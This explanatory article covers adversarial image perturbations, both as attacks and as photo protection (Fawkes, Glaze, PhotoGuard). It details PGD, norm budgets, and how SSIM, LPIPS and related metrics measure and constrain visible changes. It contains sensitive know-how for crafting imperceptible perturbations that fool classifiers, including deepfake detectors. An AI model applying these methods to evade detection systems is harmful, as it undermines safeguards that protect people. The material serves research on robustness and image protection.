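# Perceptual similarity limits on adversarial image perturbations: visible artifacts and protection strength

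## Adversarial perturbations and why they need a limit

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image that makes a machine-learning model err, or that causes a model trained on the image to learn something wrong. A person looking at the altered image usually sees little or no difference from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing, which was "ostrich" in their published examples. Over 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is less than two of the 256 levels from black to white in an ordinary digital image.

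Much of the research treats the effect as a security problem, since an attacker can use it to evade a classifier. People also add adversarial perturbations to their own photos or artwork to hinder face recognition, imitation or editing, and these are called protective perturbations. Both uses face the same trade-off. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, that stronger perturbations usually succeed more often but are easier to see. Methods therefore work within a budget, which is the largest change allowed under a stated metric.

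### How gradients produce a perturbation

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label by multiplying and adding pixel values through many layers. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the output is with a single number, the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It chooses the adjustments using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

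The same calculation works on pixels. Someone who holds the weights still and computes the gradient for the image learns which pixel values to raise and which to lower in order to make the output worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for a method called projected gradient descent (PGD) as the strongest attack of this kind, and many protective tools use it too. It runs as follows:

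1. Start with the original image, or with a copy that carries a little random noise.
2. Feed it to the model and compute, for every pixel value, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Shift every pixel value by one small, fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved further from the original than the budget allows, then return to step 2 with the new image.

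The update formula is new image = project(current image + α × sign(gradient)), where α is the step size and "project" means pulling the image back as in step 4. Because step 3 keeps only the sign of the gradient, pixels in a patch of clear sky can change as much as pixels in a patch of gravel.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, train classifiers to resist attack using ten steps of two levels each, under a limit of eight levels. Four steps in one direction reach that limit, and the remaining steps let pixels reverse direction as the gradient changes. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives an upper limit of thousands of iterations for strong attacks. The starting point seems to matter little, at least on small images. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD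 from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small perturbations can have large effects because the changes to individual pixel values add up. In a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and a shift of one level (1/255), the sum rises by about 5.9. If the same shifts had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically move by about 0.015. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and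 colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Their one-step version of the attack, the fast gradient sign method, fooled a wide range of networks.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same gap between computed and random changes in experiments on handwritten digits. Computed distortions of about 0.06 reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

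### Finished models and models still to be trained

The steps above assume a finished model, whose weights no longer change. Fooling such a model when it is used is called evasion, and some protective tools work this way. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods including PhotoGuard, which is designed to stop strangers from editing a photo with a finished diffusion model, an image generator that builds pictures by removing noise in stages. In one variant, the perturbation pushes the model's internal encoding of the photo towards that of an unrelated target, such as pure noise, so that the edit starts from the wrong encoding.

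Poisoning alters images that a model will later train on. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a face-protection tool of the same name that works this way. The user perturbs photos before posting them, someone else collects them to train a face recogniser, and the recogniser then fails on unaltered pictures of the user. Perturbing images that will be used for fine-tuning is also poisoning. In fine-tuning, someone continues training an existing image generator on a few pictures of one person or in one style. Three to five pictures are commonly enough, or around twenty for high-quality faces, according to *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025).

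Poisoning is harder in one respect, because the model it must fool does not yet exist when the owner computes the perturbation. Xu and colleagues therefore simulate the training. In each round, they update part of a diffusion model on the perturbed image, then update the perturbation against the changed model.

The choice between the two depends on the threat. A photographer worried about edits needs protection that works against a finished model, while an illustrator worried about imitators needs protection that works against fine-tuning. Success against one threat is not evidence of success against the other, and the evidence on editing is discouraging. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that in most of the scenarios it tested, edits of protected images still followed the text prompt closely, and that the added noise could even make them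 follow it more closely.

The term "attacker" can be confusing because papers apply it to different people. Technically the owner of the photo is attacking a model, which is why Shan and colleagues put "attackers" in quotation marks when they mean users. Peng and colleagues call the owner the defender and the person who misuses the images the attacker.

### Feature extractors, surrogates and transfer

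Many protective tools target a feature extractor, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers describing it, instead of using labels to raise a classification loss. Two photos of the same face should give similar lists. The optimiser changes the image, within the perturbation budget, to move its list as far as possible from the original list or as close as possible to the list of another face or style.

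The owner of a photo rarely knows which model will process it. They usually compute the perturbation on a surrogate model they do have and hope that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also works on other models. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on digit classifiers. Perturbations that fooled one small two-layer network every time fooled a slightly larger one in only 6.6% of cases. Perturbations from a heavily restricted linear classifier fooled the same larger network in 47% of cases, but they were more than twice as large. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 never fooled that network.

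Perturbations can transfer almost completely between closely related models. Xu and colleagues scored portraits generated by a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, with higher scores meaning stronger protection. The score was 21.3 for unprotected photos, 29.1 with perturbations computed on version 1.5 itself, 29.4 with those computed on version 1.4, and 26.8 with those computed on version 2.1.

### Measuring the size of a change

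The oldest budgets use Lp norms, which are formulas that reduce a list of pixel changes to one number. The two most common are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An example with four neighbouring grey pixels, each with the value 120, shows how they differ.

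| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | +8 | −8 | +8 | −8 | 8 | 16 |
| Change B | +16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The two changes are the same size in the L2 norm, but in the L-infinity norm the single bright dot is twice as large as the checkered texture. An L-infinity limit therefore allows faint change everywhere, while an L2 limit lets the optimiser concentrate all the allowed change in a few places.

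Papers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so a limit of eight of the 255 steps between black and white is written as 8/255, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and in a colour image the limit applies separately to red, green and blue. If all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture change by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is about 12.2. An L2 limit of that size would also allow a seven-by-seven square of pixels to change from black to white.

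PGD works with either norm. Under L-infinity, it keeps the perturbation within the limit by clipping each pixel's change. For L2, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes a step along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, so that pixels with more influence on the loss change more.

### What goes wrong without a limit

With no limit on how much the image can change, an optimiser that only maximises the classifier's loss may turn a photo of a dog into coloured static. It may also turn the dog into a cat, in which case the classifier is right to label it "cat". A protective tool could even replace a photo with a black rectangle, which would defeat every face recogniser, but nobody would post it.

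A limit is supposed to exclude such results. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states the underlying assumption that any change within the limit preserves the true content of the image. This assumption often fails for the common norms. In one of the paper's examples, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm leaves the bird in place. In an example from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a nearly invisible change to a photo measures 24.3, which is more than the 23.2 for a change that removes the tennis ball from it.

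Even a limit of 8/255 does not always preserve what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of very small pictures. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture now showed something else or nothing clear. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 made these judgements, so the exact count deserves some caution. The classifier was unusually resistant to attack, and earlier work they cite found that attacks on resistant networks fool people more easily. Fooling an ordinary network requires less change to the image's real content.

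A better metric could not completely settle the matter. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always places images with the same content closer together than images with different content would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. But their proof concerns content, and owners of protected photos mostly worry about milder changes, such as grain or blotches on a face that everyone still recognises. An imperfect metric can still be useful for measuring those. Mądry and colleagues themselves named richer notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research.

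### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers call a perturbation imperceptible because it stayed within a budget during optimisation, because it scored well on a similarity metric afterwards, or because people looked at the image and noticed nothing.

The same metric can be used to limit a perturbation or to evaluate it afterwards. Fawkes limits its changes with a measure derived from SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. Glaze, a tool for artists, uses LPIPS, which compares two images' activations inside a neural network. Peng and colleagues list both SSIM and LPIPS among the measures that researchers report after creating a perturbation. A good score is weaker evidence that the changes are hard to see if the same metric was used to limit them during optimisation.

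Xu and colleagues report all three kinds of evidence for one method. They set an L-infinity bound of 4/255, then measured an SSIM of 0.986, where 1 means identical. They also showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photos side by side and asked which one was perturbed, with "both images are the same" as a third option. The volunteers picked out the perturbed photo in 35% of trials at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

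Some of the 35% may be real detections. Xu and colleagues attribute all of it to guessing among three answers, which is doubtful because a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would have chosen "the same" every time and scored zero. The rise in scores between 4/255 and 16/255 is harder to dispute, and it shows that readers can infer little about visibility from the phrase "L-infinity bounded" without the size of the bound.

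A viewer who sees a protected photo online has no original to compare it with. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested that situation with 346 participants, who rated single images from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). An attack counted as imperceptible only if its images scored, on average, within 0.2 points of untouched ones. All six attacks failed this test. None of them had an Lp limit on pixel changes. Three altered colours and three used diffusion models. The target was a classifier already hardened against changes of up to 4/255, so the attacks had to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues also found that many earlier papers on such attacks did not evaluate image quality, and others relied only on automated metrics.

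## What SSIM, LPIPS and other metrics measure

The oldest similarity metrics compare two images pixel by pixel. SSIM compares small neighbourhoods of pixels, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images.

### Pixel error and PSNR

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes in pixel values. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels, with higher values for closer images:

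PSNR = 10 × log10(255² / MSE)

If every value in a picture moves by eight levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 dB. Both figures are the same whether the changes form a faint grain or a uniform brightening.

*The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment*, by SSIM's designers Wang, Bovik and colleagues, degrades a portrait of Einstein in five ways while keeping the MSE at 142 to 144. PSNR is therefore nearly the same for all five pictures, but SSIM varies widely: 0.988 for a uniform change in brightness, 0.913 for a change in contrast, 0.840 for scattered specks, 0.694 for blur and 0.662 for heavy JPEG compression.

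### The SSIM formula

SSIM works on one small window at a time. Call the window in the original x and the same window in the altered copy y. The formula uses three kinds of statistics:

- The means, μx and μy, are the average pixel values, and stand for brightness.
- The variances, σx² and σy², are the average squared distances of the pixels from their mean. Their square roots, σx and σy, stand for contrast.
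- The covariance, σxy, is high when the pixels of both windows rise and fall together, and negative when one pattern is the inverse of the other.

Three terms compare the windows:

- luminance = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)
- contrast = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)
- structure = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

SSIM is their product. Almost everyone sets C3 to half of C2, which lets the last two terms merge into one:

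SSIM = [(2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)] × [(2σxy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)]

On the 0–255 scale, C1 is (0.01 × 255)², or about 6.5, and C2 is (0.03 × 255)², or about 58.5. The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the index to floating-point data, reports that SSIM's designers called the values "somewhat arbitrary" but found that they had little effect on results.

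The luminance term loosely follows Weber's law, the finding that people notice a change in brightness relative to the existing brightness. Raising a mid-grey patch from 120 to 128 gives a luminance term of 0.998, while raising a dark patch from 10 to 18 gives 0.851. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) argues that the term penalizes changes near black far too heavily. A black patch compared with one of value 2 scores only about 0.62, although the difference is hard to see. In lighter tones SSIM is too insensitive, and the paper shows a blotchy green floor whose uneven brightness SSIM doesn't detect.

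### Noise on a flat patch and on a textured patch

The merged contrast-structure term matters most for adversarial perturbations because many of them look like fine noise. Suppose the noise has variance 16, a typical change of four levels, and is independent of the picture. Adding it to a patch of variance v raises the patch's variance to v + 16 but leaves its covariance with the original patch at v. The term then becomes (2v + C2) / (2v + 16 + C2).

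| | Flat patch, such as sky | Textured patch, such as gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the original | 4 | 900 |
| Variance with noise | 20 | 916 |
| Covariance | 4 | 900 |
| Contrast-structure term | 66.5 / 82.5 = 0.81 | 1,858.5 / 1,874.5 = 0.99 |
| Loss (1 minus the term) | 0.194 | 0.0085 |
| PSNR | 36 dB | 36 dB |

The same noise costs about 23 times as much on the flat patch, while PSNR is identical. For noise of any variance n, subtracting the term from 1 gives the loss:

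loss = n / (2v + n + C2), or roughly n / (2v + C2) when n is small

The rough version overstates the loss on the flat patch (0.24 instead of 0.19) and is almost exact on the textured one. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, write the term as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the sum of both patches' variances and C2, which leads to the same result.

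The textured patch would need noise of variance 447, or about 21 levels instead of four, to lose 0.194. This is SSIM's version of masking, the eye's lower sensitivity to changes in busy regions. C2 sets how strong the effect is on very smooth patches. Without it, the flat patch would score 0.33, and a perfectly uniform patch would score zero however faint the noise. These figures are only a guide, because real perturbations can partly follow or oppose the picture's pattern, which also shifts the covariance.

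The formula also shows how close SSIM remains to ordinary pixel error. Within one patch, v is fixed and the loss grows with the squared error. *Understanding SSIM* cites work that found a very tight statistical fit between a local MSE and SSIM without its constants (R² between 0.93 and 1), and on that basis questions whether SSIM is perceptual at all. That doubt seems too strong for the present purpose, because dividing by local variance makes the same error count differently from place to place, and an optimiser with a fixed budget can respond to those differences.

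Some patterns that people barely see score very badly. In one test from the same study, the two images carry opposite checkerboards, each of which adds six levels to every other pixel and subtracts six from the rest. On a flat area, each checkerboard has variance 36 and the covariance is −36, so the term is about −0.10. The eye blends dots this fine at a normal distance, but the formula doesn't include viewing distance.

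### From windows to a single score

The standard SSIM window is 11 by 11 pixels and gives the central pixels the most weight. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the scores from each position form a map of local similarity. The SSIM score that papers report is usually the average of this map.

Averaging the window scores can hide local damage. If 1% of the windows score zero and the rest are perfect, the image still scores 0.99. A window wide enough to include a strong edge can also hide noise beside that edge. For example, noise might appear in a smooth sky just above a dark roof. A window that covers half sky at 200 and half roof at 60 has a variance of 4,900, so noise of variance 16 lowers its score by less than 0.002, even though the sky beneath the noise is still smooth. *Understanding SSIM* found bands of these high scores around strong edges in noisy computer-generated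 scenes.

The formula takes one value per pixel, so many implementations first convert colour images to greyscale, with weights of about 30% for red, nearly 60% for green and 11% for blue. A colour change that leaves this weighted sum unchanged then does not affect the score. For example, raising red by 20 levels and lowering green by 10 changes the grey value by less than a fifth of a level. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99, and a photograph in which a red door and shutters change visibly while their grey values stay the same.

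Hameed and György instead compute SSIM for red, green and blue separately and average the three. This registers the colour change, but it weights blue as heavily as green, which contributes far more to brightness. Other software separates brightness from two colour channels and weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, tried other weights and predicted ratings best with −0.3 for each colour channel. That setting would be a poor limit on a perturbation, because damage to the colours would raise the score.

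Structural dissimilarity, or DSSIM, turns the scale round so that zero means identical:

DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2

SSIM can range from just above −1 to 1, so DSSIM ranges from 0 to almost 1. The SSIM of 0.986 that Xu and colleagues measured for their protected portraits equals a DSSIM of 0.007. Some authors leave out the division by two, which doubles every DSSIM value. The floating-point index in the *DSSIM* paper is a similarity score unrelated to this conversion.

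### Multi-scale SSIM

The visibility of a detail depends on the image's resolution and the viewer's distance. *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, 2003) accounts for this by computing SSIM at five sizes. The method smooths the image and halves its width and height four times. It compares contrast and structure at every size but luminance only at the smallest, then raises each result to an exponent and multiplies them together.

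The exponents in multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) came from an experiment in which eight people looked at sets of images, each distorted at only one scale, and picked the images that seemed equally bad. From their choices, the researchers set the exponents at 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333, from the finest scale to the coarsest. A contrast-structure term of 0.81 therefore reduces the total by only 1% at the finest scale, but by 6% one scale up. This makes MS-SSIM much less sensitive than plain SSIM to grain one pixel wide, and more sensitive to changes that span several pixels. The experiment used a fixed viewing distance, so the exponents suit some screens better than others.

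### LPIPS

LPIPS uses networks trained for other tasks, usually labelling photographs. Each layer applies a set of pattern detectors at every position of its input. Each output is called an activation, and one detector's activations across all positions form a channel. Early layers respond to features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to larger shapes and textures.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced the distance. The calculation has five steps:

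1. Feed both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, list the activations of all channels and divide the list by its length (its L2 norm).
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, then square the results and add them up.
4. Average these sums over all positions in the layer.
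5. Add the averages of all the layers.

In symbols, with x̂ and ŷ for the normalised lists, w for the weights, and H and W for a layer's height and width:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ over layers [ 1/(H × W) × Σ over positions ‖w ⊙ (x̂ − ŷ)‖² ]

The sign ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. In a layer with two channels and weights of 1, activations of (3, 4) in one image and (4, 3) in the other normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the squared distance is 0.08. If the second image's activations were (6, 8), they would normalise to (0.6, 0.8), the same as the first image's, and the distance would be zero. LPIPS therefore compares the mix of patterns detected at each position, not the overall strength of the response.

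The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed online workers a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. The training set had about 151,000 such comparisons, with two answers for each. A small additional network predicted the workers' choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusted the weights to fit these predictions to the answers. In the simplest version, training changes only the channel weights, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for another network, VGG, and leaves the large network unchanged. No weight can be negative, because a larger difference should never reduce the distance between two images. For AlexNet, nearly 80% of the weights in the first layer were exactly zero after training, compared with 28% in the fifth.

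The distortions in the LPIPS training set included noise, blur, JPEG compression, colour shifts, small displacements and the typical faults of image-processing networks, but no adversarial perturbations. People judged which of two distorted versions was closer to the original, not whether they could see a difference. Zhang and colleagues tested visibility separately by showing people two patches for one second each and asking whether they were the same. They used the results to check the metric, not to set its weights. An LPIPS of 0.05 therefore doesn't by itself indicate whether a change is visible.

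The LPIPS distance depends on the choice of network for two reasons. AlexNet, VGG and the smaller SqueezeNet have different detectors, so they respond differently to the same change. The scale is also arbitrary, because the fitting procedure rewards correct predictions of which version people prefer, and the small additional network can adapt to distances of any typical size. A distance of 0.1 from AlexNet is therefore not necessarily equivalent to 0.1 from VGG.

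Compared with SSIM, distances of this kind tend to be larger for blur and smaller for noise in which neighbouring pixels change together. Zhang and colleagues observed this with one such network. SSIM also drops when a picture moves slightly sideways, because it compares fixed positions. Its designers did not intend it for shifts or warps.

### Colour differences and just-noticeable-difference maps

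CIEDE2000 is a formula from the International Commission on Illumination for the difference between two colours. It starts from CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow, and converts the two colours into differences in lightness (ΔL′), colour intensity (ΔC′) and hue (ΔH′):

ΔE = √[ (ΔL′/SL)² + (ΔC′/SC)² + (ΔH′/SH)² + RT × (ΔC′/SC) × (ΔH′/SH) ]

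The divisors SL, SC and SH depend on the colours themselves. SC, for instance, grows with colour intensity, because people tolerate larger differences between two vivid reds than between two near-greys. The correction RT matters mainly for blues. For large uniform patches side by side, the smallest difference people notice is roughly 1. On a photograph, the formula gives one value per pixel and ignores neighbouring pixels, so it does not account for masking.

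An older formula measures colour difference, ΔE, as the straight-line distance in CIELAB. Venkataramanan and colleagues describe a colour version of SSIM that multiplies each local score by 1 − ΔE/45.

A just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change an observer can detect under given viewing conditions. A JND map estimates this threshold for every pixel of the original, usually from the brightness of the surroundings and the amount of local texture. The estimate might be three intensity levels in a clear sky and twelve in gravel. A perturbation δ stays within the map if |δ| ≤ JND at each pixel, so the map is an L-infinity bound that varies across the picture. Its quality depends on the model of vision and on the assumed screen and viewing distance. A perturbation within the map can still be visible, because changes that are invisible alone can add up to a visible pattern.

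| Metric | What it compares | Sensitive to | Largely insensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Single pixel values | Total squared error | Where the changes fall and what pattern they form |
| SSIM (greyscale) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | Noise on flat areas, blur, slight changes near black, small shifts | Colour changes at equal grey value, gradual blotches in lighter tones, noise beside strong edges |
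| MS-SSIM | The same at five sizes | Changes several pixels wide | Grain one pixel wide; colour, if greyscale |
| LPIPS | Mix of activations in a network | Blur and other changes to the patterns the network detects | Overall strength of the activations; the rest varies by network |
| CIEDE2000 | Colours, pixel by pixel | Shifts in hue, colour intensity and lightness | Texture and masking |
| JND map | Each change against a local allowance | Changes in smooth areas | Patterns across many pixels; colour, if the map uses brightness only |

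### Why thresholds do not carry over between papers

A limit such as "SSIM of at least 0.95" is incomplete unless it specifies how SSIM is computed, because resolution alone can decide whether an image passes. Wang, Bovik and colleagues recommend shrinking larger pictures to about 256 pixels before computing SSIM, by averaging blocks of pixels. For a 512-pixel image, averaging two-by-two blocks cuts the variance of independent noise from 16 to 4. If the flat patch's own gentle variation survives the averaging, its contrast-structure term rises from 0.81 to 0.94, even though the image people see is unchanged.

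Many programs skip the step of shrinking the image. In *Evaluation of SSIM*, Lin Zhang lists this omission and differences between implementations among the reasons researchers have reported different SSIM results on the same dataset. Programs that do shrink the image may follow different rules. Venkataramanan and colleagues note that under one common rule, an image 510 pixels high shrinks by a factor of two and one 520 pixels high by a factor of three.

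Venkataramanan and colleagues compared a dozen public implementations of SSIM and found that they differ in window shape and size, border handling and scaling. On one set of 3,000 distorted images, the rank correlation between SSIM and viewers' ratings ranged from 0.605 to 0.755, depending only on the implementation. According to *DSSIM*, the popular Python library scikit-image matches the original method only if the user changes two settings. The assumed range of pixel values matters even more. If a program uses the constants for 0–255 on an image scaled from 0 to 1, C2 far outweighs the other terms, and the noise that gave an SSIM of 0.81 on the flat patch gives more than 0.99999.

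LPIPS also has variants. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) omits the learned weights and takes the square root of the sum. A limit of 0.5 on this scale equals 0.25 in the original squared form with equal weights, but has no fixed equivalent with learned weights. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023), a paper on making the metric harder to attack, defines LPIPS in the squared form with learned weights, but adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.5 as the threshold above which people can see a difference. Even with equal weights, an image pair at 0.3 on the squared scale would fall below that threshold, although it measures about 0.55 on the scale for which Laidlaw and colleagues chose it.

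## Building a metric into the optimisation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) enforces an L-infinity bound by clipping each pixel value to its own allowed range. These ranges don't depend on one another, so clipping gives the nearest image within the bound, and it takes almost no computation.

SSIM and LPIPS limits do not give each pixel a fixed range. Because SSIM's 11-by-11 windows overlap, a single pixel affects up to 121 local scores, and how far its value can move depends on the pixels around it. Under LPIPS, how far a pixel can move depends on the activations of a neural network. The set of images within the limit is also generally non-convex, so the average of two images within the limit can fall outside it. No simple formula finds the nearest image within the limit. For this reason, *ARMOR++* (2026), which describes attacks on deepfake detectors, uses clipping for its L-infinity bound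 but only a penalty for its SSIM minimum.

The metric's gradient doesn't help at the start either. SSIM is at its maximum of 1 for the original image, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show which changes would lower the score least. On the flat patch of sky described earlier, noise of one level lowers the contrast-structure term by 0.015, while noise of four levels lowers it by 0.194, about 13 times as much. LPIPS in its squared form also has zero gradient at the original. An optimiser that starts from the untouched image is therefore guided only by the model's loss in its first step.

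### Penalties

The simplest solution adds the limit to the quantity that the optimiser minimises:

total = attack loss + weight × max(distance − budget, 0)

The optimiser minimises the sum of an attack loss, which falls as the attack gets closer to success, and a penalty for exceeding the perceptual budget. The penalty is zero within the budget, so the optimiser can use all of it, and grows with any excess. The face-protection tool Fawkes and the artists' tool Glaze both use penalties of this form. For SSIM, where a higher score means the images are more similar, the excess is max(minimum − SSIM, 0), where the minimum is the lowest SSIM allowed.

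A penalty is a soft limit. Suppose exceeding the budget by 0.01 would lower the attack loss by 0.5. The penalty adds 0.01 times its weight to the total loss, so exceeding the budget lowers the total loss whenever the weight is below 50.

With a linear penalty like this one, a finite weight is usually enough to enforce the limit if it exceeds the exchange rate near the limit (50 in the example). Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, argue for a stricter condition, that the weight would have to approach infinity to guarantee the limit, which means repeating the optimisation with larger and larger weights. The exchange rate isn't known in advance, however, and it differs between images. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, cite earlier work in which the best weight varied by orders of magnitude across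 images and models.

Yang and colleagues have a second objection: once an image is inside the budget, the optimiser has no reason to make it look any better. They therefore drop the "max" and let the weight λ change at every step. With T for the desired SSIM and r for a fixed rate, the optimiser maximises

loss + λ × (SSIM − T), then sets new λ = λ − r × (SSIM − T)

If T is 0.95 and r is 10, an image scoring 0.90 raises λ by 0.5, and one scoring 0.98 lowers it by 0.3. The score tends towards T from both sides, so T acts more as a target than a minimum. Yang and colleagues also keep an L-infinity clip as a fallback.

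### Lagrange multipliers

A weight that the algorithm adjusts in this way is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for breaking a limit. Hameed and György use several because they split SSIM into a luminance term and a combined contrast-structure term and set a minimum for each.

The split makes the geometry easier. Both terms have the form

1 − ‖u − v‖² / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + C)

For the luminance term, u and v are the mean brightness of the two images. For the contrast-structure term, they are the pixel values after subtracting the mean. The negative of each term is quasi-convex over the relevant region, so the images meeting any given minimum form a convex set. For the contrast-structure term, rearranging the formula shows that this set is a ball centred on a higher-contrast copy of the original pattern. At a minimum of 0.9, and ignoring the constant, the contrast may rise by up to about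 60% or fall by up to about 37%. If the minimum applies to the product of the two terms, or to an average over many windows, the set may not be convex.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation and with every multiplier at zero.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the attack loss plus each multiplier times the violation of its limit.
3. Clip the pixel values to the valid range.
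4. Raise the multiplier of every limit that the image breaks and lower the others, but never below zero. Then return to step 2.

Two more constraints keep the image in the region where the terms are quasi-convex, though one of them always holds for ordinary pixel values. An outer search adjusts the weight of the attack loss over nine rounds of 1,000 iterations for each image. Hameed and György state that the method is not guaranteed to find the solution, because the problem as a whole remains non-convex.

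Their formulas also take the mean and variance over the whole image rather than over small windows. A limit in this form doesn't account for masking as SSIM does, because it treats noise in the sky and noise in the gravel alike.

### Tests against hardened classifiers

Hameed and György first attacked a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They had trained it to resist PGD with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PGD with that bound fooled it on only 7% of the test images. The elastic-net attack, which penalises the sum of the absolute changes and the sum of the squared changes but sets no bound on any single pixel, succeeded on every image. So did an SSIM attack that started from the elastic-net results. When the SSIM attack started from the untouched image, it succeeded on nearly all.

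The gap between 7% and 100% does not show that SSIM makes a better limit, because PGD had to stay within the bound that the network had trained for and the other attacks did not. The images are more informative. The elastic-net images with the lowest SSIM were unrecognisable, while the SSIM attacks left the same digits readable. For one handwritten 3, the elastic-net result and its SSIM-refined version had almost the same L2 norm (2.69 and 2.67) and nearly equal L1 and L-infinity norms. Their SSIM values were 0.39 and 0.58, and only the refined version still looked like a 3.

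With a required SSIM of 0.8, all three attacks succeeded on more than 80% of the digits. At stricter levels, the elastic-net attack, which does not take SSIM into account, did somewhat better than the plain SSIM attack. The SSIM attack that started from the elastic-net result remained the best, which suggests that a poor starting point limited the plain version.

Hameed and György attacked three hardened classifiers using 1,000 of the very small photographs in CIFAR-10. With no minimum SSIM required, both SSIM attacks succeeded every time, while the elastic-net attack sometimes failed against two of the classifiers. Against the classifier that had resisted PGD best, the plain SSIM attack's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the elastic-net attack's at a required SSIM of 0.8, and 20 points higher at 0.9.

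The CIFAR-10 results also show that the multipliers enforce a limit only loosely. Hameed and György set the minimum for both terms at 0.99, which would keep SSIM above 0.98 if the algorithm met it. Yet 0.65% of the successful images against the same classifier had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 4.5% for the elastic-net attack, which has no SSIM limit. Hameed and György also looked at the images and found that even those scoring at least 0.95 had changes that were "not truly imperceptible".

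They also tried running ordinary PGD and keeping the successful intermediate image with the highest SSIM, which takes much less computation. At a required SSIM of 0.8, this raised PGD's success rate by about 6 to 11%. It doesn't need the metric's gradient, so it works with any measure a program can compute.

### Projecting onto an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw and colleagues adapted PGD to LPIPS. Their Perceptual PGD has to work out which step raises the classifier's loss most for a given change in LPIPS, and how to bring the image back if it ends up outside the limit. Both problems are trivial under an L-infinity bound.

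For the step, they treat both the loss and the network's activations as linear for very small changes. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss, and let J be the Jacobian, a table of how fast each activation changes with each pixel value. A step δ then changes LPIPS by about ‖Jδ‖, and the best step of LPIPS size η is

δ = η × (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖

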